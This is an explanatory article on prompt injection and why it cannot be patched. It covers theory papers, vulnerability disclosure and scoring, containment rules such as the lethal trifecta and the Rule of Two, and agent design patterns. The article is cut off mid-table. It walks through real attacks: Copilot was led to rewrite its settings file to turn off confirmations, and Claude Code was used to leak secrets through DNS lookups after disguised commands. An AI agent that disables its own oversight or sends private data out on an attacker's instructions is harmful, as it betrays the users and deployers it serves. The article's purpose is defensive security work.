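# Prompt-injection flaws that cannot be patched: how to limit, monitor and disclose them

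## What prompt injection is and why it has no patch

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a system that reads text and continues it. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as if it came from the application's developer or user. The name dates from 2022. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year running. According to Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP also noted that prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams spend heavily on defending against these attacks, so few clear cases reach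 a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier methods of attack.

The harm an injection does depends on what the model can reach. A chatbot that obeys an attacker gives a bad answer, but an agent, meaning a language-model system that acts through tools such as a mail program or a browser, can do real damage. In an invented example, a firm's assistant reads 50,000 outside emails a day, searches the firm's internal files and can send mail. One incoming email in 100,000 carries an injection aimed at this assistant, which means an attack every other day, or about 180 a year among some 18 million messages. The attacker wants the assistant to find something private and mail it out, which is called exfiltration. The attacker has no account at the firm and needs only an address to write to.

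### One sequence of tokens

When the assistant handles an email, the application first assembles a prompt by joining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request (such as a summary of the morning's mail), the email itself and any internal files that a search has found. It then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, appends it and repeats. It sends mail the same way, by producing tokens that the surrounding software recognises as a tool call and carries out.

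Developers use special markers to label which parts of the input come from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give some of these sources more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On the classifier's measure of "this is my reasoning", passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% with the original labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% when the whole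 conversation was relabelled as text from the user.

So the model was identifying the speaker mainly by how the text sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model showed the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% of the time when it showed the most.

Labeling text as untrusted cannot fully block its influence, partly because of how the model processes text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the internal state at each position includes a weighted sum over the positions before it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) splits that sum into contributions from trusted and untrusted text. When an assistant summarizes an untrusted email, the weight on the untrusted part cannot be zero,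 because then the assistant could not read the email at all. The email can therefore influence a decision to send something through the same path by which it informs the summary.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user, who types text that overrides the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to grant a discount the developer had forbidden.

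In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the system fetches or receives, such as a web page, an email or a comment in computer code. The attacker needs no access to the system, and the user is usually the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. The attacks on the invented firm are also indirect.

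Jailbreaking, by contrast, targets the limits that training has placed on the model itself, such as a refusal to help build weapons. It needs no surrounding application or third party. The terms overlap, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text impersonates a more privileged source, such as the developer. A filter against jailbreaks can check whether the requested content is harmful, but an injected request often looks harmless. Sending mail is the assistant's job, for example, so a request to send it is an attack only when it comes from someone with no authority to make it.

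### Why SQL injection has a fix

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its carelessly written code pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command before sending it to the database. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a further command, and the database will run both commands.

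A parameterised query removes the cause of SQL injection. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the customer's name, and the database parses it as a lookup with one value missing. The application then sends the name separately, and the database inserts it as a value. Because the parsing is already over, the database treats any SQL in the name as ordinary text, which matches no customer. Nobody has to recognise the attack or anticipate its wording. Telephone companies made a comparable repair when callers learned to control switches by whistling into the receiver. They stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*).

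The same approach does not work for the email assistant. The developer can write a template with a gap for the email, but the model processes the template and the email in the same computation, where, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". It has no earlier stage in which it parses the template and determines what it will do before taking in the email as an inert value.

Putting markers around the email does not restore the missing stage. Pant and colleagues point out that ordinary markers are tokens from the shared vocabulary, so an attacker can type them. A developer can prevent this forgery by reserving certain markers and stripping them from incoming mail, but that does not stop an email between the real markers from sounding like the user.

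Even a perfect equivalent of SQL's parameterised query would not fully solve prompt injection, because people often want an assistant to act on what an email asks, whereas a database never needs to treat a customer's name as a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the assistant should act depends on whether the approval is real. A defence that blocked all influence from the email would ignore true approvals along with false ones.

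### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C proposes that engineers stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and treat it as a confused-deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that a user with less authority tricks into misusing its own. In the textbook example, a compiler on a shared computer is allowed to write to the billing file because it logs its own use there, but ordinary users are not. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite the file.

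A known remedy is for the compiler to use the caller's permissions for any file the caller names, and its own permissions for the log. This works because the compiler can always tell which file name came from the caller and which came from its own configuration.

The email assistant is also a deputy, because it has permission to read files and send mail and outsiders do not. Unlike the compiler, it cannot keep track of who asked for what. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a mitigation that ends them. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the post suggests that a language model may be unsuitable.

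The post is somewhat inconsistent about how strong its claim is. In one place it says prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". Its reasoning rests on how current models work, so it supports a firm working rule for anyone building on those models, but is weaker support for a prediction about every future design.

### Impossible, unknown or only probabilistic

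People who call prompt injection unpatchable may mean that a fix is impossible, that nobody knows of one, or that the only defences are probabilistic, making a successful attack less likely without ruling it out. The evidence for these three claims differs considerably.

There is good evidence that no fix is known. In September 2022 the software developer Simon Willison still hoped that model providers would offer a clean separation between instructions and user input. Two years later, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) observed that the field had no established definition of such a separation or test for it, and proposed a measure. In June 2026 the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel said that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries within the token sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).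 Newer models do ignore most crude injections. Researchers have also proposed models that keep instructions and data apart internally but, as *ResumeShield* (2026) notes, a team that uses a hosted model cannot make that change.

The claim of impossibility rests on several recent mathematical results, each with conditions attached.

Pant and colleagues define semantic-faithful control to mean that a model's decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how it is encoded. They assume that untrusted text enters the computation behind those decisions, that the model can infer where text came from only through representations shared by trusted and untrusted text, and that training covers finitely many of a practically endless number of encodings. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest achievable error in telling them apart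 is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between their internal representations, which is 1 when the representations never overlap and 0 when they are identically distributed, so any overlap means some error. They conclude that nothing working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

However, a model without this guarantee may still resist attacks. In the paper's small test, two models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. Nor would having the property make a model immune to injection, since it could still obey a plainly worded instruction in an email. The theorem also does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which ordinary software outside the model authorises each tool call.

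Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian derive a limit with a shorter argument that applies to any agent, whatever its internal design. In their argument, the assistant sees exactly the same information in two situations. In one, the user really did approve a reply, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Because the information is the same, the assistant must send the reply with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore goes wrong with probability *p* in the attack and 1 − *p* in the legitimate case. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

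The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Whether one does depends on the deployment, and a reliable check, such as asking the user, makes the situations distinguishable again. An experiment by the same authors suggests that attackers can get close to such a pair fairly easily when the check is absent. They had one model repeatedly rewrite emails to an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and instructed to act without asking the user first. The assistant sent unauthorised mail in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails before rewriting. The most common successful approach was to fabricate an earlier message from the user.

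A narrower theorem concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no wrapper can be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics mechanically. The proof assumes that the space of prompts has no gaps, so a prompt can change gradually from safe to unsafe. A continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must then do the same to some prompt exactly on the boundary. The basic theorem establishes only this borderline case, and proving that a wider region of prompts fails requires an extra condition on how steeply the danger rises. The result does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, filters on outputs, human review, or filters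 that block prompts outright.

Probably the most widely publicised of these results is about jailbreaking. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of rules cannot prove every mathematical truth, to the guardrails around a model. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which summarised the result in June 2026 as showing that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The formal proof shows less than that. Its unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, and the paper moves from there to evasion of the guardrails without a separate proof. No prompt could evade a system that blocked every prompt, so the conclusion also needs some requirement that the system stay useful. The accompanying practical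 advice, to keep searching for new attacks and to plan for recovery, does not depend on the theorem.

Taken together, these results rule out certain guarantees under stated conditions. They do not show that every possible design must fail.

Model-level defences are only probabilistic. Training, marking untrusted text and filtering all make an injection less likely to succeed, but none guarantees that it will fail. The system as a whole can also have defences that don't depend on probability. For example, the invented firm could configure its mail server to refuse any message from the assistant to an outside address, and no wording in an email would change what the server does. Containment means limits of this kind, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. It reduces what an injection can achieve if the model follows it, but doesn't make the model any harder to confuse.

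Prompt injection is "unpatchable" in the limited sense that no known change removes the underlying weakness. Developers can often still block a specific way of exploiting it in a given product.

### Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) names Spectre and the weaknesses of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) as existing flaws in computing that cannot be fully patched. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which save time by predicting the next instructions and running them early. A processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can use them to infer secrets. Removing the cause would mean losing much of the speed gained by prediction. BGP is the system that the internet's networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. Its original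 design has no way to verify these announcements, so a false one can divert other people's traffic, and the protocol is too entrenched to replace.

Sinha and colleagues write that in both cases the industry patches specific exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and layers its defences so that it doesn't depend on any single one. Processor makers and operating-system developers block particular variants of Spectre. Network operators filter suspicious announcements and publish signed records of which network may announce which addresses. None of this removes the root cause, and both technologies are still widely used.

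The comparison is only partly encouraging, because prompt injection is easier to attempt. Exploiting Spectre generally requires running code on the victim's machine and measuring tiny differences in timing, and abusing BGP requires control of a network's routing. With prompt injection, as Willison wrote in 2022, anyone who can construct a sentence is a potential attacker. Willison also pointed out that earlier mitigations may stop working after any model upgrade, because the new version may respond differently to the same prompt.

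Sinha and colleagues see one advantage for AI in that its users are not yet locked into insecure designs the way the internet is locked into BGP. That advantage may not last. In June 2026, according to Poireault, Fogel thought most organisations were deploying agents faster than they could govern them.

### Developers, deployers, finders and the usual route to a patch

At least three parties have a stake in a flaw like this. The developer makes the model or the product built on it. In the invented case, the developer is the company that sells the email assistant, and if that company builds on another company's model, both are developers. The deployer is the firm that connects the assistant to its own mail and files. A finder is anyone who discovers a flaw and reports it, such as a researcher who learns that a certain kind of email makes the assistant leak documents. The developer can change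 the product, while the deployer decides what the assistant is allowed to access and bears most of the loss if files leak.

For ordinary software, these parties follow an established routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the developer gets time to prepare a remedy, and the details are published afterwards. The flaw usually receives a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability. The developer also publishes an advisory, which tells users who is affected and what to do, in most cases to install a newer version. For AI flaws that have no patch, Sinha and colleagues recommend separating the kind of weakness from the particular vulnerability, as security catalogues already do with CWE entries and CVEs. If the researcher's email works because the assistant automatically loads images from any web address, the developer can turn that off and issue an advisory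 in the normal way. But the developer has no version to offer that fixes the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in the mail it reads.

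## Sorting a report into what can be fixed and what cannot

Suppose a finder reports an attack to the company that sells the email assistant. The finder emailed hidden instructions to a test account, and the assistant searched the account's files and sent a contract to an outside address. The company cannot promise to fix prompt injection, but if its engineers treat the report as one more example of an unsolved problem, they may close it and leave a repairable bug in the product. They will do better to split the report into the attack text, the model's tendency to obey it, and the surrounding software that let the model cause harm by obeying.

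The attack text is the email. A filter can block that wording within hours, but the attacker can reword it, so the filter is a temporary measure and does not justify closing the report. The tendency to obey the email is part of the model. If another company makes the model, the developer can send it the example, and further training may make such attacks succeed less often. The surrounding software is everything else, including the search that could reach the contract and the mail tool that accepted any address without asking the user. Engineers often find ordinary bugs here that they can fix in the usual way.

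To test whether the software is at fault, an engineer submits the hijacked model's tool call by hand, with no model involved. In this case, the call is an order to mail the contract to a certain address. If the contract goes out, the software permits the harm regardless of why the model made the call, and the bug will reproduce every time. If the software rejects the call, the finder's result depended on something else, such as a user who clicked "approve", and the engineer investigates that next. After the repair, the same call should fail. Without this test, the company might switch to a newer model that does not act on the finder's email and consider the problem solved, even though the mail tool would still send any file to any address.

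### GitHub Copilot and its own settings file

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in AI tools, mostly coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarised the first fifteen reports and noted that every attack began by exposing a model to untrusted content. The software failures that followed were more varied, and Rehberger's reports on GitHub Copilot and Claude Code show how to separate them from the injection.

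Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red, *GitHub Copilot*, describes an attack on the Copilot agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code. Copilot normally needed the user's approval to run a command, but it could save files straight to disk in the project folder without asking. One file in that folder holds the editor's settings, including an experimental option that turns off all confirmations. An attacker could plant instructions in a source file or a web page that led Copilot to turn this option on and then run a command the attacker chose. Rehberger made it open a calculator, and also showed that it could download malware and put the machine under remote control.

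Blocking the attack text would have achieved little, because the instructions could arrive through almost anything Copilot read. The software bug was that the agent could edit the file that controlled its own supervision. A reviewer could recognise this bug without knowing anything about language models.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it by then and released a fix on 12 August. MITRE's public record of CVE-2025-53773, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. It does not list VS Code, the separate program in which Rehberger had demonstrated the attack, so a deployer who relied on the record alone could have missed that VS Code was affected.

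The fix closed the reported route, but Rehberger had also warned Microsoft about other files that Copilot could write. One defines tasks for the editor to run, and others configure other agents working in the same folder. Rehberger does not say which of these the August release covered. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects public posts about the flaw, includes a November 2025 post in which a researcher announces a bypass of the fix and links it to a new Microsoft fix, CVE-2025-64660.

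The model's tendency to obey injected instructions also remained. The Stack reported that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tried attacks against Copilot Chat in VS Code. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them better than the other models tested, but he could still trick it reliably.

### Claude Code and its pre-approved commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs most commands. To avoid constant questions, its developers had pre-approved a short list of commands that they considered safe. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger found this list in the program's code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out four network utilities, ping, nslookup, host and dig, all of which look up domain names. A lookup normally ends at a server that the domain's owner controls. If a hijacked agent adds a stolen password to the front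 of a name in the attacker's domain and looks it up, the attacker's server receives the password.

Claude refused Rehberger's direct attempts to read a file of secret keys and refused to contact domains known for security testing. It complied once Rehberger disguised the command's purpose and used an unfamiliar domain. A developer who tried only the direct attempts might have concluded that the report was wrong.

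Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing the four utilities from the allowlist. Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. The official record for CVE-2025-55284, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), gives the cause as "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". It mentions untrusted content only as something an attacker needs to exploit the flaw reliably. The record is a good example of sorting because it identifies the allowlist as the bug, which Anthropic could repair, and treats the model's tendency to obey as a standing condition.

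Anthropic kept pre-approving actions, and the same kind of mistake turned up again in 2026. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* reports that the agent's web-fetching tool had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. The agent could therefore visit an attacker's pages there without asking, which let the attacker receive data. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so it was already in the product when Anthropic repaired the list of commands. Anthropic might have found it then by searching for every pre-approved action that could send data to an outsider. According to Willison, Rehberger reported a similar error in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, which both trusted web domains where anyone could rent space.

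### One record for the class and one for each instance

After such a repair, a developer needs a way to say truthfully that the specific flaw is fixed but prompt injection is not. The scheme that Sinha and colleagues recommend allows this by giving the class an entry like those in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of kinds of weakness, and giving each instance, meaning one way of exploiting it in one product, its own CVE. The class entry stays open until someone finds a fix. Each instance has affected versions, a repair and a closing date.

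When Sinha and colleagues wrote, MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE list, had already added an entry for this class. *CWE-1427*, added in November 2024, covers products whose prompts leave the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directions. Few people file under it. By August 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 19 vulnerabilities that referred to the entry. Rehberger's Copilot case is filed under the older category of command injection (CWE-77) and his Claude Code case under operating-system command injection (CWE-78), so a deployer who searches for CWE-1427 will miss both.

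The wording of CWE-1427 may add to the problem. According to one of its notes, a different entry might fit when the prompt draws on third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. This can happen in indirect injection, which is how outsiders attack agents. CWE-1427 also lists cleaning user input as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any known fix. But some of its examples show a better way to file these cases, as chains in which prompt injection leads to a second weakness, such as running arbitrary code. If Microsoft and Anthropic had recorded their flaws as chains, each record would have shown both the bug that the developer fixed and the weakness that remained.

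### Reports that succeed only some of the time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that worked for the finder may fail for the developer. MITRE recommends running each test case several times, and testing again whenever the developer changes the model. Several runs are too few to reliably reproduce an attack that rarely succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 2%, ten attempts will all fail about 82% of the time. The developer would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

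Ten failures in a row therefore prove very little, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Observing 300 failures in a row lowers that limit to about 1%. Even an unreliable method can be enough for an attacker. Someone who sends the invented firm 50 emails, each with an independent 2% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

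For a fair retest, the finder should state the product and model versions, the settings and permissions in use, what counted as success, and how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. The developer can then repeat the attack under the same conditions and submit the resulting tool call by hand. If the call goes through, the bug is real even if the attack rarely succeeds, though the success rate affects how urgent the repair is. When the harm involves no tool call, as when an attacker slants a summary, the repeated runs are the main evidence.

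### Severity depends on what the attacker gains

MITRE describes the consequences of CWE-1427 as "entirely contextual" because the harm depends on what the model can access. A developer should rate a report by what the attacker can read, change or disrupt, and by what has to happen for the attack to work, not by how clever the prompt was or how surprising the model's answer was.

The two Rehberger cases show the difference. Both records give a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Copilot's flaw scored 7.8, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, because an attacker who can run any command can read, alter or destroy what is on the machine. Claude Code's flaw scored 7.1, with high impact on confidentiality alone. The breakdown by type of harm is more useful than the gap between the scores, which means little because they come from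 different versions of the system, 3.1 and 4.0.

CVSS has no field for how often a model follows an injected instruction. Because an attacker can usually try again, it is safer to score the harm as if the model had followed the instruction and to report the success rate next to the score. Conditions outside the model still affect the score, so an attack that needs the victim to approve a clearly worded request should be rated lower than one that runs as soon as an email arrives.

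Severity also depends on the deployment. An attacker gains much less from the finder's email if the invented firm has blocked its assistant from sending mail. The developer should rate the product as it ships, state which settings the rating assumes, and let each deployer adjust the rating for its own setup.

### What vendors' reporting policies accept

Someone who finds a flaw first needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from product lists by the market-research company Gartner. They searched bug-bounty platforms, the web and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts, then checked the vendors' own sites. For 96 vendors, or 36%, they found no reporting channel. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and the rest accepted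 reports without paying or gave only a contact address.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted which kinds those policies accepted and which they excluded:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failure | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
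| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, which is a small sample. A policy that does not mention AI does not necessarily exclude it. The coding tool Cursor, for example, had no AI rules in its policy but had still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. No policy excluded unauthorised access to data or authorisation failures, so a finder will probably do better to report that an outsider can read a customer's files, with the injection as the means, than to report that the model follows hidden instructions.

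The vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws, including prompt injection. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the results were not reproducible, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Requiring impact is reasonable because finders must then show what an attacker gains. Requiring reproducibility is riskier. Meta's policy excluded issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and a strict reader could use that wording to reject an attack that empties a mailbox but succeeds only once in 50 attempts.

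A bounty that pays per repair can reasonably exclude flaws that cannot be patched. OpenAI argued that model security issues suit bounties poorly because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". But a vendor that rejects a whole report on these grounds also rejects any repairable software bug in it. As a compromise, some vendors accepted AI issues through a separate, unpaid channel.

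Someone who finds a flaw in a product built on another company's model may not know which company to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that the product's vendor either forward relevant reports to the model's maker or name the model and point finders to the maker's policy.

Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related policy changes, the most by Microsoft, between 2018 and August 2025, when their data end. The policies quoted above may have changed since then, so a finder should read the vendor's current rules before testing.

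### When "works as designed" is a reason to close a report

A vendor can accept every fact in a report and still close it on the grounds that the product did what its designers intended. Willison found that in "an alarming number of cases" vendors had not fixed Rehberger's findings within the 90 or 120 days they were given. He judged that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the tools much less useful.

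A recent dispute over what can be fixed concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to outside tools. In a common setup called stdio, the application reads a command from its configuration and runs it to start the tool's server on the same computer. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in the spring of 2026, objects that Anthropic's official development kits run whatever command the configuration contains. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run commands on the machine. OX listed ten affected products, three of which had patches at the time of publication. In most of the ten, the attacker got in through a web interface or a settings form. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection was enough, with no click by the user.

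OX asked Anthropic to restrict the kits to a list of allowed commands or to servers declared in a manifest. OX says Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and saying that developers who use the kits are responsible for checking input. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record, and the rest is OX's description.

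Anthropic has a serious case for its position. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out, on a project page about security reports that does not mention OX, that a malicious server can already run any code once a user has started it. They add that the stdio arrangement "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants isolation has to provide it. The security company ARMO observes that programmers' machines have long held configuration files that run commands, including tasks that an editor starts when someone opens a folder. A list of allowed commands would not be a sure remedy either. According to a press report on longform.social, the agent framework Upsonic had such a list, but one of the allowed programs would run any other command passed to it. The same report names a dozen other projects, including LangChain and Cursor, whose maintainers also consider the behaviour intended or think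 that other controls, such as a user's confirmation, reduce the risk enough.

The case against is that this design assumes a trusted person writes the configuration, and an agent that reads untrusted text can break that assumption. Rehberger had found that Copilot could write, among other files, the editor's task file in ARMO's argument. OX also argues that a single change in the kits would protect every product built on them, whereas its own thirty-odd separate disclosures had left many products unrepaired. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations* (2026) takes a similar view of MCP's risks in general. It advises against treating them as isolated problems to patch at the interface, and calls for rework that begins with the protocol's design. According to Kale's *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026),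 the July 2026 revision has since moved the other way, shifting enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

Splitting the report settles part of this dispute. The feature is meant to start a server from a configured command, so Anthropic can fairly call that behaviour intended. But nobody intended a web page to choose the command, so Windsurf's developer cannot use Anthropic's answer to close the report against Windsurf. Whether Anthropic should also add a check depends on how much harm it would prevent and how many legitimate uses it would break. OX has a good argument about scale, but the Upsonic bypass suggests that a manifest would be better than a list of commands.

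A developer can reasonably close a report as "works as designed" after naming the assumption that keeps the design safe and showing that the product enforces it or that deployers can. For stdio, the assumption is that untrusted text cannot reach the configuration, and a deployer can check that. GitHub gave deployers nothing comparable to check after a finder showed that an indirect injection could make Copilot's command-line version download and run malware without approval. It validated the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", according to sarelta's *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*. If a developer keeps a risky behaviour because the product needs it, the report belongs in the open record for that class of flaw, along with the reason and the conditions under which the behaviour is dangerous.

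## Limiting what a hijacked system can do

Even after a developer fixes the ordinary bugs in a report, the model will still sometimes obey an attacker, so the rest of the system has to be safe when that happens. According to David C, if a model can call a tool, an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. To judge the danger to the invented firm, a developer would therefore ask what a stranger could do with a search box over the firm's files and a "send" button in an employee's mailbox. Filters and training make it less likely that the stranger gets this access, but only containment reduces what the stranger can do with it.

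### Privileges drop to those of the author

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger who emails a company has no right to search its files or send mail as an employee, so the surrounding software should block the model from doing either while the stranger's email is in its context (the text it is working from).

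This adapts the remedy for the confused compiler. The assistant, unlike the compiler, cannot keep track of who asked for what, so the software lowers the assistant's permissions for the whole session. If the context holds text from several people, the assistant can safely keep only the permissions they all share. Its permissions stay low until the software starts a fresh context, because a summary of the stranger's email can still carry the injection after the email is gone.

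*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects defences of this kind to the Biba integrity model, which is older than language models. Under that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data and may not then change anything above it. The paper also points out that such schemes are fragile, because the software has to label each piece of text correctly when it arrives and usually treats whatever the user types as trusted. If an employee copies a paragraph from a web page into a request and it contains an attacker's instructions, those instructions get the employee's privileges.

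Applied strictly, the rule also forbids some useful jobs. To carry out the request "Tell this customer when the order will arrive", for example, the assistant must read an outsider's email, look in private files and send a message, all in one job. Most of the designs below try to allow some of these jobs without letting the outsider control what the assistant searches for.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

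Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a simpler test for the risk of data theft. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls the untrusted content can trick it into fetching private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The firm's assistant has all three, and a single tool sometimes does too. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

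External communication is the hardest part of the trifecta to recognise. Any web request can carry stolen data in its address, even one that loads an image, and so can a link when the user clicks it. Willison lists exfiltration flaws in more than a dozen products since 2023 and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel that let data out. Those fixes do not protect a deployer who recreates the trifecta by connecting tools from different suppliers.

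The trifecta covers only data theft. An injection can make the assistant delete an invoice, or ask a colleague to approve a payment, without any route out of the firm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously, so a person has to approve its actions or the developer needs some other reliable check.

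Meta gives the example of an email assistant much like the firm's. The assistant would satisfy the rule if it read mail only from trusted senders, ran without any sensitive data, or sent mail only to trusted recipients unless a person had checked the draft. An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through. For example, it might browse the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access.

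Meta acknowledges that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also does not address excessive privileges, ordinary mistakes by the agent, or false information in its answers. Its categories miss other risks too. A trusted sender can forward an attacker's text, and a colleague approved as a trusted recipient can receive a fraudulent request. An agent with no private data can still post something damaging under the deployer's name, unless the deployer counts that account as a sensitive system. Deployers can use the rule to find the most dangerous designs quickly, but they still need to look more closely at designs that pass.

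### Six design patterns and what each gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a principle close to the privilege rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models. Their six patterns therefore restrict the agent to certain kinds of task, and each pattern still leaves some attacks possible.

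| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action by influencing the request | Anything the developer did not list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email | Tasks whose next step depends on what the data says |
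| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents and short answers |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text and puts its answers in variables the planner cannot open | Falsify what a variable contains | A planner that can react to the text |
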